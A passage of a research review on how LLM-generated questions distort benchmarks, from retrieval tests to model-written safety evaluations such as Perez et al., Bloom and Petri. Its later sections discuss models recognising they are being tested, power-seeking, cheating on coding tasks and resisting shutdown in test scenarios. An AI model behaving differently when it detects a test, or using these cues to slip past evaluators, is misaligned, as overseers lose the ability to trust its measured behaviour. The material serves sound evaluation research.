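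The large fall in Hit@5 is better supported. It remained in a statistical test that accounted for the different mix of subjects, and it appeared in six of the seven largest categories the two sets shared. Even so, the scores on student questions are hard to interpret, because a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5%, the same as the best of the three configurations.

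The comparison covers one faculty and one generation tool on its default settings, and a different prompt might have produced shorter questions. The students' questions came from a survey because the chatbot had no usage logs yet. Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. The real difference in length could therefore be smaller.

### Shortening the questions isn't enough

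Generated questions differ from real queries in more than length, so having a model shorten them does not fully solve the problem. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tried this in *The Coverage Illusion*, using 1,000 real queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia. They had GPT-5.2 write another 1,000 from the encyclopedia's articles, then had a second model turn these into keyword phrases. One real query was "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy), while one rewritten query was "impressionisme fransk maleri 1800-tal stil" (impressionism French painting 19th-century style).

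One study tested whether it was worth using an expensive search method in which a language model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches with that answer. On real queries, the method found sources 86.4% of the time, compared with 72.2% for ordinary hybrid search, a gain of 14.2 points. On generated keyword phrases, the gain was 32.9 points. These phrases were short but still described a subject in rich vocabulary, whereas real users tended to name an article's topic, which simple word matching finds easily.

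The headline figures for how many searches need a language model's help, over 90% of generated queries but only 27.8% of real ones, don't seem to be based on the same rule. The 27.8% are queries for which hybrid search found nothing. The methods that use a language model found sources for 93–95% of generated queries, and hybrid search trailed them by 32.9 points, so it failed on roughly 40% of the keyword phrases, not 90%.

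In Warsaw, the generated questions made word matching look more useful than it was, while in Denmark they made it look less useful. A builder therefore can't correct for unrealistic wording by assuming it always favours one kind of system.

### Effects on scores and rankings

In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) compared 51 web search queries written by people with 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older Google model. The paper's word counts imply that the human queries averaged about 5.8 words and the generated ones about 8.6. Search systems of all types tended to score higher on the generated queries. Scores on GPT-4's queries were still 0.059 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) in a statistical model that allowed for length and difficulty, so length doesn't fully explain the difference. The source of the queries affected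 the systems' scores more than their order. These findings are tentative because they rest on only 31 generated queries from one collection.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) examines when generated questions rank systems correctly, using four sets of human questions. Two sets came from people using a software company's internal help chatbots. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions to match each set.

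In the first experiment, the chatbots differed only in their search settings, such as whether they gave the answering model one, five or ten passages. The chatbots ranked mostly the same on human and generated questions. The average Kendall's tau was 0.84 for one measure of answer quality and 0.67 for two others. But there were only four chatbots, and those given more passages usually answered better, so almost any test would produce the same order. In the second experiment, the chatbots had the same search settings but different answering models. The rankings often disagreed, and some correlations were negative.

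Users asked questions like "What is a query in data connection?", while the generated questions were generally more specific and technical. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that vague questions leave more room for different answers than precise ones, and that models differ in how they use that room. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on the questions it generated. The human side of the comparison may favor some models too, because an expert produced the answers in the two company sets by editing ones a chatbot had already given.

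The agreement in the first experiment doesn't contradict the Warsaw result. Van Elburg and colleagues varied how many passages the system fetched, while Kucia and Gawlik varied how it found them, which depends much more directly on the words in the question.

### Knowledge of the answer in the question

A language model has learned about most subjects in training, so hiding the source text from it may not keep specialist knowledge out of its questions. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) measured how often such knowledge gets into search queries. They used 100 topics for which 263 crowdworkers had read a short backstory and typed what they would search for. In one backstory, a friend is worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow outbreak. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A language model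 wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which uses terms that most people would learn only from the search results.

A program flagged any non-generic term that was prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the backstory and from every crowdworker's query on that topic. It flagged 7.40% of the non-generic terms in 77,004 queries written by eight models, and at least one term in 97 of the 100 topics. Some prompts included text or terms from the documents by design. When the prompt contained only the backstory and a plain instruction, the program still flagged 6.84% of the non-generic terms, and a third of the queries contained a flagged term.

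Three people checked 220 of the flagged terms and judged that 45.5% would have required research. Another 45.0% were things an ordinary person could know but would be unlikely to type in a first search, and the rest were in the backstory after all. So the share of terms that depend on knowing the answer may be about half the share the program flags.

Explicitly instructing the generator to avoid unsupported terms reduced the share of queries with a flagged term from 33.5% to 20.7%. Choosing among hundreds of finished queries worked better, giving a query with no flagged terms for 99 of the 100 topics, although the program that chose the queries also judged whether they were clean. A language model would be a poor replacement for the human checkers, since six models classed as common knowledge 16–32% of the terms that people said required research. Newer generators aren't necessarily better,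 since 71.9% of GPT-4.1's queries had no flagged terms, compared with 62.6% of GPT-5.4's.

These terms explained less than 2% of the variation in search scores. The broader difference in vocabulary had a larger effect. Human assessors had already graded 91% of the top-ten documents retrieved by the crowdworkers' queries, but only 59% of those retrieved by the plain generated queries. The usual score counts ungraded documents as irrelevant, so the generated queries scored lower than the human ones (0.161 against 0.203). They scored higher on a measure designed to tolerate missing grades, so how easy generated queries look can depend on which documents have been graded.

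### What the measures of difference miss

*Validating Search Query Simulations* (2026), a review of 24 papers, divides the checks on simulated queries into two groups. Some test whether anyone can tell simulated queries from real ones, and others test whether the two produce similar search results. Similar results are weak evidence of similar wording. *Validating Simulations of User Query Variants* (2022) points out that simulated queries can match real ones in average performance without resembling them.

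Length is the easiest feature to measure. Kucia and Gawlik compare the lengths of generated and student questions using Cliff's delta, the share of random pairs in which the generated question is longer minus the share in which it is shorter. They report a value of 0.917; a value of 1 would mean that every generated question is longer than every student question. Questions of realistic length can still be unrealistic in other ways, as the Danish keyword phrases show.

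People also write queries of different lengths for different systems, so generated questions have no single length to match. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (2024), participants typed an average of 4.19 terms into a search engine and 6.06 into a chatbot. They phrased 17% of their search engine queries and 73% of their chatbot queries as questions. Prompts in *Search Arena* (2025), a collection from 11,650 users of chatbots with web search, average 57.1 words. A benchmark with every question cut to seven words would be a poor test of such chatbots.

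Researchers can also compare vocabulary. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (2024) studied questions in Indonesian and Sundanese and found 8,596 distinct words in those written by people and 6,677 in the generated ones. For the topic of crackers, people asked about a particular kind, rambak crackers, while a model asked for the common main ingredient. But a count of distinct words doesn't separate a word like "rambak", which reflects what a local person knows, from one like "prion", which may come from the answer.

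Embedding distance compares the meanings of whole questions and misses much of the difference in wording, because developers train embeddings to give sentences with similar meanings similar numbers. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) reports correlations above 0.93 between the embeddings of generated and original queries, yet dense search found considerably more of the relevant documents with the original queries.

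The result also depends on which human questions the builder uses for comparison. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) had six models write car searches for Autotrader UK, an online marketplace, under nine prompts. They trained a search-interpreting program on each set and tested it on queries written by hired annotators. The program was more accurate when its training set's embeddings were closer to those of queries that annotators wrote from scenario cards (a rank correlation of −0.92 between distance and accuracy). Closeness to real customers' searches predicted accuracy much less well (−0.35).

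Finally, a builder can train a classifier, or ask a language model, to tell the two sets apart. If it succeeds, the sets differ, but the difference may be as trivial as a question mark. It may also fail just because it is a bad classifier. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) tried this with tables of data instead of questions. A small Llama model labelled 98.3% of the tables from one dataset as real and every table from another as synthetic, so it couldn't tell real tables from synthetic ones in either dataset.

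### Personas, logs and hired writers

A common remedy is to give the generator a persona. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) turns a search about antibiotics and nausea into a curious child's "How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up?" One search system's quality score fell from 0.35 to 0.10. Such variants can show that a system is sensitive to wording, but they aren't evidence of how children search, even if they sound plausible.

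The Autotrader experiment compared queries generated with personas to real searches. Generated queries averaged 17.6 words and real ones 4.8. Adding personality traits to the plain prompt made the queries longer and less like real searches. Instructions about sentence form, such as writing in fragments, made them more like real searches, but seem to have made the models drop words such as "under" and "from". Each query was supposed to express a fixed set of search filters. If a benchmark used those filters as the answer key, a query missing its price limit would be an invalid item. Details from the personas also appeared in the queries. One query asked for cars "within 30 miles of Doncaster" when the intended search had no location.

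With logs of real questions, a benchmark builder doesn't have to guess how people write. But a new product has no logs, and old logs contain personal information, which led Ventirozos and colleagues to discard 257 of 15,562 logged searches. Someone must also find the correct answer to each question, and in Warsaw nearly half the students' questions had no matching document. A builder can instead use a small number of real questions to guide the generator. *CASTLE* (2026) does this with survey responses or real queries, while a version that relied on another technique alone produced wordy queries of several sentences. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that prompting ordinary assistants to play the user works poorly, and instead trains a model to do so on real users' messages.

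Benchmark builders can also pay people to write. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers through the freelance marketplace Upwork to write conversations between a user and an assistant, on subjects such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. Writers first passed a paid trial, and usually two or three other professionals reviewed each conversation. The collection, UPHELD, is entirely in English and has human ratings for 800 conversations with 9,203 turns in total. Everyone was paid at market rates, so a small team could hardly produce a new version every few months.

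Hired writers don't have a language model's habits, but they still follow instructions. Theirs asked for natural dialogue and also for longer, more complex conversations. A writer who composes both sides of a conversation also knows what the assistant is about to explain, unlike a real user. The assignment affected how long Autotrader's annotators made their queries. They averaged 15.0 words when they worked from a card describing a scenario and a list of everything the query had to include, and 9.5 words when they made up their own searches. Even the shorter average was about twice that of real customers.

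### Generated questions as a coverage test

Kucia and Gawlik want builders to keep using generated questions. Their 1,851 questions cover all 165 sources, so they can reveal a page that the search never finds. The students' questions would leave most of those pages untested, since a quarter of the ones with a source are about the academic calendar. A student with an unusual question about thesis rules still needs the right page. Long, precise questions are suitable for testing the modest claim that the system can find each document when someone asks for it clearly.

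They also recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from the intended users before choosing a search method. This takes little effort and would reveal a drop as large as the one in Warsaw, but the sample may be too small to choose between two similar methods. If half of 100 questions have no matching document, 50 remain, and with a hit rate near 50% the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points.

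## Tests of model behaviour and safety written by models

In Warsaw, generated questions made one search method look better than it was, but the right source for each question could still be checked against the faculty's documents. A test of behaviour measures a model's tendencies, such as flattering its users or trying to gain power, and nobody knows beforehand how often a particular model does these things. The answer key only records which option shows the behaviour. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks that option, and if the wording of the questions raises or lowers this percentage, there is no outside figure to check it against.

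Wording can easily change which answer a model chooses. One generated question asks whether the model would like to become President of the United States. The "yes" option includes a wish to serve the greater good, while the reason given in the "no" option is that the job is too much responsibility. A model that answers "yes" may be responding to the altruism as much as to the power. If the reason given for "no" were that only a human being should hold the office, more models would presumably choose it, even though the question would still be about power. By contrast, a clumsy rewording of a factual question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" may confuse a model but does not change the correct answer.

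### The first large collection

The question about the presidency comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2023), which was first released in 2022 and made this practice popular. Perez, Ringer and colleagues used language models to produce 154 datasets about personality, politics, ethics, social bias and the risks of advanced AI.

For 133 of the datasets, the generator wrote statements that a person with a certain trait would agree with but others would not, and statements that the person would reject. It produced 5,000 samples of each kind. A second model, trained on people's judgements of which replies are more helpful, then estimated how likely such a person was to agree with each statement. The researchers kept up to 500 statements of each kind, choosing those where this model was most confident that the answer key was right. To test a model, they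 showed it each statement and asked whether the statement was something it would say.

The 16 datasets on advanced AI use multiple-choice questions, which are harder to generate. The researchers wrote ten examples for each dataset and included five, chosen at random, in every prompt. From 60,000 candidates they kept the 500 that the second model rated highest for relevance and a correct answer key. They did this once with the tested behaviour as option A and once as option B, so a model that always chose the same letter would score 50%.

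Across the project, crowdworkers agreed with the answer key on 90–100% of examples. For the 133 datasets of statements, three workers checked each example in a sample of at least 100 per dataset. A majority agreed with the key on 95.5% of these examples, and the average relevance rating was 4.4 out of 5. For the advanced AI datasets, workers also wrote questions from similar instructions. Other workers' answers matched the key for 97% of the human-written questions and 93% of the model-written ones.

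High agreement shows that the key picks out the answer a person with the trait would give, but not that people without the trait would answer differently. Perez and colleagues describe a dataset meant to detect whether a model agrees with the philosopher Derek Parfit. Many of the statements he was supposed to reject were ones almost anyone would reject, such as statements supporting slavery. The key is correct for these, but a model can match it without sharing any of Parfit's distinctive views.

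The filter seems to have made the statements more extreme. One worker had expected more statements from the middle of the scale and found the psychopathy statements mostly obvious, such as a claim to feel no remorse. Perez and colleagues suspect that ranking statements by the second model's confidence favoured prototypical examples. A test made of such examples can miss a mild tendency. Other workers complained that many statements were slight rewordings of one another, though not all workers agreed.

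Perez and colleagues also warn against taking the answers at face value. A model may produce a sentence expressing a desire for wealth just because that sentence is a likely continuation of the text. Their results therefore concern what models write, and even a perfectly worded question of this kind would not show what a model would do if it had the chance.

### The same trait measured with two sets of questions

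In 2024, researchers re-examined the advanced AI datasets, which contain 24,500 questions, about a third of them written by people. If human-written and generated questions measure the same trait equally well, a model should show the behaviour about equally often on both. On average, the percentages for the two kinds of question differed by 14 points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The largest gap was for power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the generated ones.

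This extreme case may be due more to an error in the answer key than to wording. The researchers report that the keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely inverted, but don't state whether they corrected them before calculating the percentages. If the key was inverted in just one of the two sets, the correct figures would be either 25% and 12% or 75% and 88%, a gap of 13 points instead of 63. But Haiku's average over the 16 categories would fall by only about 3 points, and the differences were statistically significant in 14 categories, so an inverted key can't explain the general pattern.

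The two sets also differed in format. Human-written questions had consistent headings, ended with "Answer:" and sometimes offered as many as eight options. The generated ones had irregular headings and always offered two options. A few contained hints. In one, the generator added a note after the first option that choosing it would show the system was seeking influence, and in another it wrote "PICK THIS" after an option. Small changes in format can change a model's answers, so part of the gap may come from format rather than from how the questions were phrased.

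To compare the content of the two sets, the researchers computed an embedding for each question with its options and reduced the embeddings to points on a flat map. A straight line across the map separated human-written from generated questions with 99% accuracy. This surprised the researchers, who had trouble telling the sets apart when they read random samples. They asked a language model to describe the differences, and it suggested formality, readability, real-world context and certain topics, such as politics and the economy.

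They then generated new questions with a 2024 model in place of the early version of Claude that Perez and colleagues had used. The new questions reduced the gap in responses to 2–3 points and the accuracy of the line to 70%. A better model wasn't enough to achieve this; they also had to extract the main topics from the human-written questions, such as supervision and the American presidency, and tell the generator to write about them. Since the model, the format and the topics all changed, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

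### Why the human questions are not the standard

The researchers left the topic instructions out of the final datasets, although keeping them would have allowed them to report that their new questions agreed with the human-written ones. They did this because the human-written questions don't cover every important topic and have faults of their own. A language model graded all the questions from 1 to 10, giving the human-written ones an average of 7.2, the original generated ones 8.1 and the examples written by Anthropic's researchers 7.5. These grades are weak evidence of quality, because an LLM judge may favour the style of language models. The rubric also favoured questions that describe a realistic situation over those that ask directly about a preference.

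A more basic reason not to trust either set is that a crowdworker who writes questions about power also chooses the situations and the temptations. If the questions in one set are about running a book club and those in another are about running a country, a model can reasonably answer them differently, and neither percentage is the model's true level of power-seeking.

Without a standard, the researchers looked for faults detectable within a single set. In their limit test, they tell a model to answer every question in the most power-seeking way it can, and then in the least power-seeking way. On a good set, the score should fall from close to 100% to close to 0%. If a model gives the same answer under both instructions, the question may be confusing or have a wrong key, or its subject may cause the model to refuse. The researchers recommend revising or discarding such questions. The test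 would also expose an inverted key, because the most power-seeking answers would then score close to 0%.

The limit test can show that a question is able to register the behaviour, but it doesn't detect wording that biases a model towards one option. Suppose a model can reach both 0% and 100% on each of two sets of questions when instructed to. Without instructions, it could still score 25% on one set and 88% on the other, and both sets would pass.

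The results also depend on the model that takes the test and on the instruction. The researchers used GPT-4o Mini and found that automatically tuning the instruction could extend the range by up to 35 points. Some questions about self-awareness had a narrow range because one option was a claim to be human, such as loving spicy food, which models did not choose even when told to. The test makes little sense for questions about abilities, because telling a model to be as self-aware as possible doesn't give it knowledge of its own architecture.

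Two further measures describe how varied the questions are. Normalized volume ratio measures the smallest box that contains all the embeddings, relative to the whole space. A single odd question can enlarge the box considerably. Embedding diversity entropy instead measures how evenly the questions spread out in different directions. If a share pᵢ of the variance lies along direction i, and there are d directions, the entropy is

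E = −(1 / log d) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

An even split between two directions gives an entropy of 1, and a 90% to 10% split gives 0.47. The new datasets scored 2.9% higher than the old ones on volume and 1% lower on entropy, so they were about as varied. The researchers have little confidence in these measures, and a high value wouldn't show that the questions cover the right situations.

### From fixed questions to generated conversations

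Newer tools have models write entire scenarios, so that a tested model has to act instead of describing its preferences. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, presented a tool that does this for any behaviour a researcher can describe. Its starting point is a file called a seed, which contains the description, any example conversations, the choice of models and settings such as the number of turns. The tool then works in four stages:

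- **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples and writes a detailed account of what the test should measure.
- **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios, including the simulated user and the instructions given to the tested model.
- **Rollout.** A model plays the user and simulates the results of any software tools while the tested model responds.
- **Judgment.** An LLM judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour.

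The main result is the elicitation rate, usually the share of conversations that score at least 7. The tool generates new scenarios each time it runs, so the researchers advise publishing the seed with every result.

*Bloom* acknowledges that nobody knows the true rate of a behaviour, so it tests its tool on models with a known difference. The test compared Claude models instructed to display ten quirks, such as flattery or growing steadily more enthusiastic, with the same models without the instruction. The elicitation rates clearly separated the two versions for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. This is good evidence that the tool can detect a strong tendency, but weaker evidence that a gap between 20% for one model and 25% for another reflects a real difference, which is closer to what people want from a comparison of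 commercial models.

Gupta and colleagues also labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Both may have had an advantage, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes. The comparison shows that the judge scores finished conversations much as a person would, but not that the scenarios were realistic or a fair sample of situations in which the behaviour could occur.

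The choice of generator strongly affects those scenarios. When four models each wrote 100 questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's were almost all neutral, Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than the others did, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Adding two politically charged examples to the seed made the questions more charged in both directions. The model that plays the user also affects the results. With the scenarios held fixed, most models brought out the growing enthusiasm strongly, and the quirky and ordinary models' scores differed by about 6 points on the 10-point scale. When GPT-5 played the user, they differed by only 1 point.

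The settings used to generate a test can change which model looks worst. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how often they favoured themselves when asked to judge a competition, and measured how well the rankings agreed across settings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples in the seed, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the generator did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, so its position is fairly reliable, but the order of the other three models is not.

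### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens validity because the model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use, or worse if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model stated too often that it was in a test.

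A tested model can recognise a generated scenario as a test from cues in several places. In Anthropic's tool Petri, one model, the auditor, follows a short written instruction to play the user and simulate the software around the tested model. Unlike *Bloom*, Petri explores many behaviours at once. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates cues that come from the task itself from cues caused by a poor simulation. A scenario about blackmail needs an opportunity for blackmail, even if that looks suspicious, but an implausible user or a tool that returns inconsistent results can be fixed.

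To reduce the avoidable cues, Anthropic added a language model that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if the message seems unrealistic. Staff also rewrote the instructions by hand, adding specific names and background so that the auditor had less to invent. The two changes together reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the automatic check alone and 21.7% for the rewritten instructions alone. These figures count only cases where the model said it was being tested, so they could miss cases where it noticed but didn't say so.

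The extra realism also made it harder to tell whether a model had behaved safely or had missed the temptation. Several models now took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably because the temptations came later and sat among mundane material. Anthropic staff read the conversations and found that some models had missed or ignored them. The test doesn't show how a model that overlooked an incriminating email would have handled it.

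Three language models judged every conversation, but the release reports no comparison of their scores with human labels. Anthropic says Petri's scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because the absolute numbers depend on how many of its 181 instructions could provoke the behaviour being scored. The same limitation applies to the percentages from the 2022 questions. A score can therefore support the claim that one model deceives users more often than another in these scenarios, but not the claim that a model deceives users 5% of the time.

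Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism more directly. They showed a judge model one Petri conversation and one real conversation, and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the Petri conversation as the real one, so 50% would mean that it can't tell the difference. In programming tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating, the rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts (the standing instructions a product gives its model), tool definitions and code. The judge often described the original tests as too clean, but did so much less often once they contained real code.

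Sometimes the scenario itself was the problem. In a test of whether a model would resist being shut down, using real materials raised the win rate only from 15.0% to 19.3%, even after the researchers had rewritten the scenario. The judge also tended to misclassify real conversations as tests when they involved harmful requests. Removing everything that looked suspicious would therefore remove those requests too, leaving a realistic test of only harmless situations.

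Greater realism has not had a consistent effect on behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. In later work from 2026, researchers had the tested model criticise the auditor's messages so that the auditor could improve them. This roughly tripled the win rate for three of the four models, though it remained below 50%. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. The researchers suggest that the rewritten scenarios were less harmful and applied subtler pressure, which the Claude models gave in to more often. If so, the rewriting changed more than the scenarios' realism, and evaluation awareness alone can't explain the change in scores.

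These tools are now influential. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over Petri's development in May 2026. Anthropic has also combined Petri with *Bloom* and released an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. A generator therefore doesn't have to invent the prompt or the software, but a model still writes the user's messages.

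### Whether the style of the text gives a test away

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked directly. It used 413 conversations from tests and 333 from real use. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that can make this distinction when asked may not make it unprompted.

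The style of model-written text affected these judgements of how test-like a conversation was. Li and colleagues took real programming conversations in which six models had been the assistant, and had each of the six judge them all. Differences between the models that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements. Every model, including those from OpenAI and Google, judged the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use.

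Users might bring different tasks to different assistants, so the researchers ran another experiment to separate the tasks from the style. They kept only the user's first message and the assistant's reply, then replaced the reply with one written by the judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, average test-likeness was higher with the original replies than with the judge's, by 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 0.31 for two GPT models. Replacing the replies also moved Opus's conversations from least test-like to most test-like. The users' tasks had therefore made its conversations look slightly more artificial, and its style had more than offset this. The replacement replies have the judge's own style, so the experiment compares each assistant's style with the judge's rather than with no style.

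This experiment varied the responses but not the users' messages. It shows that the style of generated text affects whether models judge a conversation to be a test. A generator's style in the questions could plausibly matter too, but the experiment didn't measure that. Petri's conversations, in which a model writes the user's side, averaged about 0.83 for test-likeness among three leading models. That was among the lowest of 13 benchmarks, several of which consist of questions written by people, which can still look like exam questions.

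Evidence about the questions themselves comes mostly from small models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters whether a prompt came from a test, and why. In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the stated reasons concerned test-like formatting or artificial details such as invented website names. The share fell to about 60% in models with around 12 billion parameters, which more often recognised a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Part of the experiment compared real chats with GSM8K problems, which people wrote, so these cues are not limited to generated questions.

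Kissane and colleagues came closest to testing the wording of generated messages on its own. For tests of flattery, they showed the judge only the user's first message, once from Petri and once from a real chat. They then gave the auditor a file of real messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations as inspiration, but its messages became hardly any more convincing.

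## Why a model scores higher on questions it wrote

Benchmark builders usually want one of the best available models to write the questions, and that model is often among the models being compared. Self-bias, a model's advantage on the test it wrote, can then distort the ranking. A higher score on its own questions isn't enough to show self-bias, because the questions may be easier for the other models too, as GPT-4-Turbo's CondaQA questions generally were.

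### Measuring the advantage

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, allow for difficulty by dividing a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. If K reference models score r₁ to r_K, a model that scores m has a relative score of

K × m / (r₁ + … + r_K).

Self-bias is the model's relative score on the test it wrote minus its relative score on a human-written test.

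Suppose the reference models average 60% on the human-written test and the generator scores 72%, a relative score of 1.20. On the generator's own test, which is easier, the reference models average 70% and the generator scores 91%, a relative score of 1.30. Its self-bias is the difference between the two relative scores, 0.10. With no self-bias, it would have scored 84% on its own test (1.20 × 70%). The generator therefore scores 19 points higher on its own test, 12 because the questions are easier and 7 because of self-bias.

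Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and QwQ-32B, write tests to compare with two written by humans, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (which they used to test language understanding). The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Some models scored lower, relative to the others, on almost all the generated tests than on the human-written ones. A statistical check suggested that two of them had seen MATH problems in training. Memorized answers raise a model's relative score on the human-written test, which hides its self-bias and makes the other models look more biased than they are. This doesn't affect the averages, because the seven generators were also the reference models, so their relative scores on any test average exactly 1 regardless of which models memorized answers.

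The formula works less well when a test is very easy. If the reference models average 90%, no relative score can exceed 1.11, so a strong generator can appear to have negative self-bias only because its lead over them is capped.

### Style, subject and wrong keys

A model could have an advantage on its own questions because it understands its own wording better, because it chose subjects it is good at, or because it repeats the mistakes it made in the answer key. Yuan and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each explanation:

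- To measure the effect of style, they had each model reword the human-written questions and kept the human keys.
- To measure the effect of subject, they took the questions each model had generated and had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reword and answer them.
- To measure the effect of wrong keys, they kept the human-written questions and had each model supply the keys against which it was then marked.

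In each case they calculated how far the model's relative score rose above its relative score on the original human-written test.

| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Favourable subjects | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wrong keys | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

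The percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects, which is larger than the self-bias it is supposed to explain, by a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding. The 67% for wrong keys in mathematics is therefore not their share of self-bias. The three effects may overlap. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of wrong keys, because a model may make more mistakes when it answers human-written competition problems than when it writes keys for its own questions. Wrong keys probably still matter most, because their measured effect is so much larger than the other two.

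The figures for subject are the least certain. Yuan and colleagues meant to base them on human annotators, but considered this impractical across so many settings and used o3-mini instead. That model has its own style and makes mistakes, and it may share more of those mistakes with the two other OpenAI models in the study than with the rest. The total self-bias doesn't depend on o3-mini, because the tests used for comparison came with answer keys written by humans.

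The style experiment may underestimate the effect of style, because a model that rewords a human-written question keeps the question's facts and structure. When a model writes a question from scratch, it also decides how much to explain and which clues to include.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that, on average, models agree with their own answers at least as often as with one another's. Suppose model A answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and model B does so 40% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no". Two answers from A match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from B with probability 0.52. An answer from A matches one from B with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. The result holds for the average over all models, but an individual model whose answers vary a lot can match a more consistent model's answer key more often than its own.

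### How wrong keys change the ranking

Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and s the chance that its answer matches a wrong key. The model earns (1 − e)a on the sound items and es on the faulty ones, so

observed score = (1 − e)a + es.

Suppose 5% of the answer keys are wrong. A model that correctly answers 92% of the questions with correct keys and matches a wrong key 10% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.879. The model that wrote the questions correctly answers only 90% of those with correct keys but repeats 60% of its mistakes in the wrong ones, so it scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.885 and ranks higher.

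In general, wrong keys put the weaker model ahead when its lead in s, multiplied by e/(1 − e), exceeds its deficit in a. With the example's lead of 0.5 in s, 5% wrong keys can conceal a deficit of up to 2.6 points. In *SILENCER*, o3-mini judged 12.3% of the seven generators' mathematics keys to be wrong, enough to conceal a deficit of 7 points at the same lead.

Wrong keys can also raise the scores of models that had no part in writing them. For such a model, s is the chance that it gets the question wrong, multiplied by the chance that its wrong answer matches the generator's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models' wrong answers match on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give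 33%, and 42% of the time on the other, where it would give 13%. A model that gets half of the badly keyed questions wrong, and gives the generator's answer in 60% of those cases, would have an s of 0.3.

Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Some of the agreement may be an artefact of errors in a leaderboard's answer key, because two models that both give the right answer then count as agreeing on a wrong one.

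The best models lose the most when other models share the question-writer's mistakes. A model that answers every wrongly keyed question correctly has an s of 0 and loses all of those marks. Kim and colleagues showed this effect by using one model's answers as the key for the others. Scores rose for models less accurate than the key-writer, especially those from the same company, and fell for more accurate models. A benchmark that uses its generator's answers as the key without checking them would therefore tend to underrate any model better than the generator.

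### Translation, where there is no answer key

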